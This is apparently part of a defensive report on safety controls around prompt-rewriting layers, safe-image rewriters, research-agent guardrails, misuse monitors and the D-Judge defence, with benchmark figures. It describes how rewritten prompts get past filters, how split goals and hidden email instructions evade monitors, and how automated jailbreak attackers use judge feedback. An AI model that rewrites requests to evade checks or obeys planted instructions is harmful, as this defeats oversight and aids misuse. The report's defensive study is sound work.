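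They also tried adding simple filters to the agent trained only for correct answers. Blocking unsafe queries reduced the harmful rate from 36.3% to 31.1%, while removing unsafe documents instead reduced it to 35.2%. The filters had limited effect because the agent could still write harmful answers after reading only safe documents.

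## Controls on rewriting components

The weak results from filtering a search agent's queries and documents suggest that how well a control works depends on where it is placed. A product with a rewriting layer has at least five places to put one.

| Where the control sits | What it can check | What it can miss | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the original request | The user's own words and stated purpose | Harm that the layer or the target model adds later | Refusals of alarming words with innocent aims |
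| Inside the rewriter | The request and the draft rewrite | Harm that appears only in the result | Changed meaning and extra delay |
| On the rewritten text | Exactly what the target model will receive | Intent that the rewriter removed | Blocks caused by words they never wrote |
| On the output | The finished picture, answer or report | The purpose, if the output looks harmless | Waiting for work that the product then discards |
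| Across a session or account | Patterns over many requests | People who spread work over several accounts or companies | Less privacy and some wrongful suspensions |

Only systems with a rewriting layer block requests because of words the user never wrote. If someone asks for a picture of a surgeon at work and the rewriter adds blood, a filter on the rewritten text may block an ordinary request.

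### Filters that miss the same cases

Companies often use several filters, and how well they work together depends on whether they miss the same requests. Suppose filter A misses 20% of harmful requests and filter B misses 10%. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the requests that A misses, so 2% of all harmful requests get through. If A misses every request that B misses, 10% get through.

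In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

The last term is 0.1 if the two filters' errors are independent and 0.5 if they overlap completely. Testing each filter separately can't measure that overlap, so a company needs to record both filters' decisions on the same requests.

Two filters are more likely to miss the same content when they read the same text or use the same underlying model. A check on the user's words and a check on the finished picture have less in common. OpenAI's two filters for ChatGPT Images 2.0 were fairly close to independent in instant mode. Based on their separate miss rates, 2.9% of violating images would get past both if the filters were fully independent, and the actual figure was 3.9%.

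A and B together block more harmless requests when their errors are independent than when they overlap. If A wrongly blocks 3% of harmless requests and B wrongly blocks 2%, together they block about 5% when the errors are independent but only 3% when they overlap completely.

### Why the original request should travel with the rewrite

Suppose someone asks an image service for a realistic photo of a named councillor taking a bribe, to post before an election. The rewriter changes the request to a press-style photograph of a man in a grey suit accepting an envelope in a car park. The new prompt leaves out the councillor's name and the plan to deceive voters, so a filter that checks only that prompt is unlikely to block it.

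In *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) show how much a rewrite can change a service's decision. They wrote 20 prompts that the image generators DALL·E 3 and Midjourney both refused, then ran them through POSI, a rewriter they had built to remove harmful content. DALL·E 3 accepted 18 of the rewritten prompts and Midjourney accepted 19. Acceptance alone can't establish whether POSI removed the harm or only hid it, because either could have produced the same result.

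A checker that receives both the original and the rewritten prompt can determine whether the layer removed the harmful part of the request or only reworded it. It can also identify what the layer added. If a vague question about chemistry comes back with quantities and a procedure, the layer supplied those details, which is direct evidence of uplift.

The case is stronger for planners because a list of subtasks can completely hide the user's goal, as it did from Claude in tests by Ding and colleagues.

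A product can check the original request and still keep the benefit of a safe rewrite. When the original raises concern, the product could make its later checks stricter, for example by blocking images with a risk score above 0.4 rather than the usual 0.7. A request for a gory battlefield could then still become a picture of smoke and mud, which would be impossible if the product blocked every request whose original wording looked harmful.

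Some rewriting layers exist to remove personal details before an outside model receives the request, so attaching the original request to the rewrite would defeat their purpose. For these layers, the original should go to a checker that the user already trusts, and the outside model should receive only the rewrite.

### Rewriters built to remove harm

Researchers have built several rewriters designed to remove the harmful part of a prompt and keep the rest. All of them give up some faithfulness to the original request in exchange for safety, and they differ mainly in how they determine when to intervene.

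POSI rewrites every prompt once. Wu and colleagues first trained a small language model on harmful prompts paired with cleaned-up versions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then rewarded it for rewrites that led the image model Stable Diffusion to produce less inappropriate pictures that still matched the original prompt. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of inappropriate images fell from 49% to 24%. Without the reward stage, it fell only to 38%.

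One of the classifiers used to produce these figures also supplied the safety reward, which could make the results look better than they are. A classifier not used in training showed a similar relative drop, from 25% to 13%.

Safety could add up to 5 points to the reward, while matching the original prompt could add at most 0.31. POSI also trained only on harmful prompts, so its training never covered leaving harmless ones unchanged. These two choices may explain why it changed 74% of harmless prompts in a later test.

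POSI's results also include a real example of the two-filter problem. Giving Stable Diffusion a list of unsafe concepts to avoid reduced the share of inappropriate images to 27% without POSI. Adding POSI lowered it to about 13%, as expected if the two methods worked independently. But when Wu and colleagues added POSI to a version of the model retrained to forget unsafe concepts, the rate stayed at 24%, the same as with either method alone.

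A rewriter that never sees the generated image can't correct its mistakes. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore trained a model that examines the original prompt and the latest image, then either keeps the image or revises the prompt. The share of inappropriate images fell from 49% to 18% after one round and to 13% after up to three. The extra rounds made the images match the original prompts less well, lowering the similarity score from 0.233 to 0.212.

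A larger version of the same rewriter accepted the picture within three rounds in 89% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. The larger model's pictures matched the prompts better (0.239), but slightly more of them were inappropriate (16%).

VALOR, the system in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, decides whether a prompt needs rewriting before changing it. It checks for banned words, for similarity in meaning to known unsafe phrases, and for combinations such as a solemn place and an unsuitable act. It also looks for prohibitions, because an image model given "naked running is forbidden" may draw naked runners. The whole process adds roughly 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

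One of VALOR's tests compares detecting unsafe prompts before rewriting with rewriting every prompt. On prompts that might offend social norms, 91.5% of images were safe with no moderation, 96.8% with the full system, and 97.3% when the system rewrote everything. Rewriting everything therefore added only half a percentage point of safety but changed every harmless prompt, whereas the full system wrongly flagged 6.5% of them.

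Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) prove in *SPOT* that no method can make an image model safer without changing what it draws, and they give a formula for the trade-off. If a prompt's average risk is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.1, the distribution of images must move by at least 0.4, where 0 means no change and 1 means no overlap with the original. A prompt already below the limit needs no change.

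SPOT therefore looks for the nearest prompt that is safe enough. A language model proposes rewrites, and the system picks the one with the lowest

cost = distance + α × max(0, risk − τ).

Distance measures how far the meaning has moved from the original, τ is the highest acceptable risk, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. In an invented example, τ is 0.1 and α is 5:

| Candidate | Distance | Risk | Cost |
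|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Moderate edit | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Complete rewrite | 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.2 |

SPOT chooses the moderate edit. An unchanged harmless prompt has a cost of zero, so no rewrite can have a lower one. SPOT then generates the image, and a separate model checks it against the same limit. If the image fails, the process starts again.

The SPOT paper also compares SPOT with the other rewriters. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with harmless prompts taken from 3,000 ordinary image captions.

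| Rewriter | Inappropriate images from harmful prompts | Harmless prompts left unchanged | Match between harmless prompts and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | – | 33.4 |
| POSI | 16% | 25.9% | 28.5 |
| Iterative refinement | 8% | 54.9% | 30.1 |
| VALOR | 16% | 92.4% | 33.3 |
| SPOT | 4% | 97.7% | 33.4 |

The two systems that left most harmless prompts alone also kept the best match. SPOT did best on every measure, though its designers ran the comparison. They report 14.2% to 44.4% fewer inappropriate images than with strong earlier defences. These are relative reductions, so the low end is a small change, such as a drop from 7% to 6%. The reduction compared with no defence is much larger.

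For 3.6% of prompts, no image passes SPOT's check within the allowed number of attempts, and SPOT returns the last one anyway. A company could easily fix this by having its product refuse at that point.

Video creates a further difficulty because a scene that starts harmlessly can become harmful. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men arguing in a car park. The prompt mentions no violence, but a video model may turn the argument into a fight.

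TrajShield predicts the beginning, middle and end of the scene in text before any video is generated. It scores each stage for harmful content, for escalation from the previous stage and for where the scene is heading. It then rewrites the action from the earliest risky stage onwards, which might turn a fight into a tense standoff, but keeps the characters, setting and style.

TrajShield reduced the average attack success rate across six commercial video models from 70.2% to 17.8%. On OpenAI's Sora 2, it cut the rate from 90.7% to 20.9%, while asking a language model to clean up the prompt reduced it only to 51.6%. On 300 harmless prompts, the match between prompt and video barely changed for Sora 2 and Pixverse but fell from 0.717 to 0.701 for Google's Veo 3.1. Zou and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts TrajShield changed, so its selectivity is hard to compare with SPOT's.

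### Guards at each stage of a research agent

Harm can enter a research agent at more points. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, a system that guards four of them: the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the final report. The guards on the request, plan and report revise mild or moderate problems and stop the process for severe ones. The guard on sources marks malicious pages and gives them the lowest score.

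Huang and colleagues tested the same agents with and without the guards on 828 requests, some harmful and some harmless. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, they added the guards one at a time.

| Guards in use | Successful defences | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
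| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The guard on the original request provided about 60% of the improvement. This comparison favours that guard because the researchers added it first, which left less for later guards to catch. Unnecessary refusals also fell, possibly because the guard reworded awkward requests before the agent could refuse them.

Even with all four guards, nearly half the defences failed. On their own tests, the guards on the request, plan and report missed 36%, 10% and 61% of problems. Based on the product of these rates, only about 2% of harmful requests would be expected to get past all three. Part of the gap between that estimate and the actual failure rate comes from the tests, since each guard was tested on different material and the benchmark also contains malformed requests. Still, a company that multiplied its guards' miss rates could badly overestimate its protection.

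When a guard has low confidence in a decision, DeepResearchGuard sends it to the user to confirm, and the user can mark the content as safe. This suits an honest researcher with an unusual topic, but an attacker would approve their own request, so a public product would need someone other than the user to decide.

### Reading the whole sequence

Stage guards can still miss a harmful goal that a user has split into innocent requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work, including many with split goals. They set each monitor's sensitivity so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split goals, while one that read the whole conversation caught 96%.

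A 10% false alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, the better monitor would flag about 104 harmless sessions for every harmful one it caught. It could still select sessions for a slower, more careful check.

A monitor's performance also depends on what it judges. The monitor that read everything and judged the overall intent was little better than chance at detecting when an agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. A version that read the same text but judged the agent's actions caught 99.7% of those cases and 94% of the split goals. Judging actions suits research agents, which read a lot of text their users didn't write.

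Pramod and colleagues also measured timing, crediting a monitor only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that judged overall intent met this standard in 17% of harmful sessions, mostly because it flagged too early. This figure understates the monitor's usefulness, since many of the early flags fell on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, which is a sensible time to intervene.

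False alarms after refusals are more troubling. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which it had already declined the harmful request. Stopping these sessions protects nobody, but a refused request may still be worth recording for decisions about accounts, because the user did make it.

These monitors need only the text, whereas the probe that Chen and colleagues used to stop WebThinker needs the model's internal states. But all the transcripts are synthetic, and good results on them are little evidence of how well the monitors would work against attackers who know about them and adapt.

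### Disrupting an attacker's feedback

The controls described so far can't be applied to a rewriter on the attacker's own computer. However, automated attackers usually need feedback, which they get by having a judge model score each answer. They use the score to revise the next request, much as a prompt optimiser does. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) interferes with that score.

D-Judge rewrites the target model's answers before the company sends them out. The new wording usually makes a judge model rate them as more harmful. The attacker's software may then wrongly record a success and stop early, or build on an attempt that failed. A separate check rejects any rewrite that changes an answer's meaning.

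D-Judge cut the average success rate of five automated multi-message attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. The next-best defence in the main comparison cut it to 40.4%. Gong and colleagues scored the model's answers before D-Judge rewrote them, so the rewriting couldn't improve D-Judge's results by distorting the scoring.

Some of D-Judge's effect depends on attackers stopping too soon. When the strongest of the five attacks continued after an apparent success, its success rate under D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still well below the 73.0% it reached without the defence. A stronger judge also helped the attacker. In another test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, D-Judge reduced the success rate only from 65.2% to 34.8%.

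D-Judge preserves the meaning of a harmful answer, so it does not remove the harmful content. A person who reads the answers can ignore the misleading scores. Gong and colleagues also say D-Judge is unlikely to work against prompts that attackers have already perfected on another model. It should supplement output filters rather than replace them.

D-Judge makes answers worse and slower for honest users. The average score on a conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, though scores on an instruction-following test hardly changed. At the reported speed, D-Judge would add about four seconds to a 500-token answer in ordinary use. It could also mislead outside safety testers, who use the same kinds of judge model as attackers. Its rewrites raised the harm score from a StrongREJECT judge in more than half of the eligible cases.

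### Refusals, logs and limits on scores

A rewriter's refusal is useful only if the product acts on it. If the product sends the original request to the target model anyway, the attacker gets no uplift from the rewriter but still avoids one of the checks. A product that relies on its rewriter to remove harm should therefore stop processing a request when the rewriter refuses it.

Logging both the original and rewritten versions of a request would let a company investigate whether its rewriting layer had helped someone cause harm. The log should also record the rewriter's version and each filter's decision, since companies often update their rewriters and filters. Keeping only flagged requests would save space but leave out the ones the filters missed, so the company also needs to keep a random sample of the rest. People put private things in prompts, so this data needs strict access rules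 and early deletion.

A company that sells prompt optimisation can restrict the scores it accepts. Rejecting a score labelled "harm" is easy but not enough, because optimising for correctness also weakened safety in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The company can prevent harm more reliably by testing the winning prompt on harmful requests and withholding it if it is less safe than the starting prompt. This works whatever the customer calls the score, and also catches harm the customer didn't intend. Marking off users' text, the defence Zhao and colleagues tested, addresses the separate problem of planted feedback.

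Safety testers have good reasons to optimise for harm, so a service would need a way to approve them.

### Should users see the rewritten text?

Showing users the rewritten text helps them catch mistakes and helps outside testers trace where harmful content came from.

The objection to showing users the rewritten prompt is that attackers also learn from it what an effective prompt looks like. They can work out which details the layer removes and take the improved text to a service with weaker filters.

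Skilled attackers can get similar rewrites from a free model, so hiding the rewritten prompt would mostly inconvenience honest users and testers. The case for hiding it is stronger when the attackers are novices or the layer adds specialist knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to show the rewrite only after the request has passed the safety checks. An attacker would still learn that a check had failed, but not how to word the request better. Approved researchers could see both the original and rewritten prompts in every case.

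### Acting on accounts

Providers can make repeated attempts harder by suspending accounts. An optimiser can keep trying after a refusal, but not from a suspended account. Attackers can respond by opening new accounts, buying access from resellers or dividing the work among companies.

Penalizing users after a single flag would punish many honest people. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and someone makes 200 such requests a month. If the errors are independent, that person has an 87% chance of at least one false flag each month. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about murder would be flagged more often. Providers therefore need to look for patterns, such as many versions of the same refused request within an hour. They should also have a person review serious penalties and let users appeal.

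### Testing the layer on and off

A sound test runs the same requests through the same product with the layer on and off. Half the requests should be harmful and half harmless, with some of the harmless ones on alarming subjects. The target model, the filters and the number of attempts should be the same in both conditions. For the harmful requests, testers need to measure how often the model complies, how useful its answers would be to an attacker, and what share of them the filters catch.

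An invented result shows why all three matter.

| | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, out of 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Filter recall | 90% | 75% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 10 | 15 |
| Average usefulness of those answers | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total harm points | 3 | 9 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 20 | 35 |

The layer reduces compliance by 40% but triples the harm that reaches users, because the remaining answers are more useful and harder for the filters to catch. It also blocks more legitimate requests.

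The testers should save the unfiltered and filtered versions of every output, along with each filter's decision, to see whether the filters miss the same cases. If the product uses something like D-Judge, which changes answers, the testers must score the original answers. People who don't know which condition an answer came from should check a sample of the judge model's scores, including some for answers it rated harmless.

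A test also needs enough requests, because the difference between 10 and 15 harmful answers could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a company would need nearly 8,000 harmful requests in each condition. Smaller teams can learn more from the results before filtering, where harmful answers are more common.

Testers could estimate V, the comparison with an attacker's best alternative, by adding a third condition in which they first improve the requests with a free rewriter and leave the product's own layer off.
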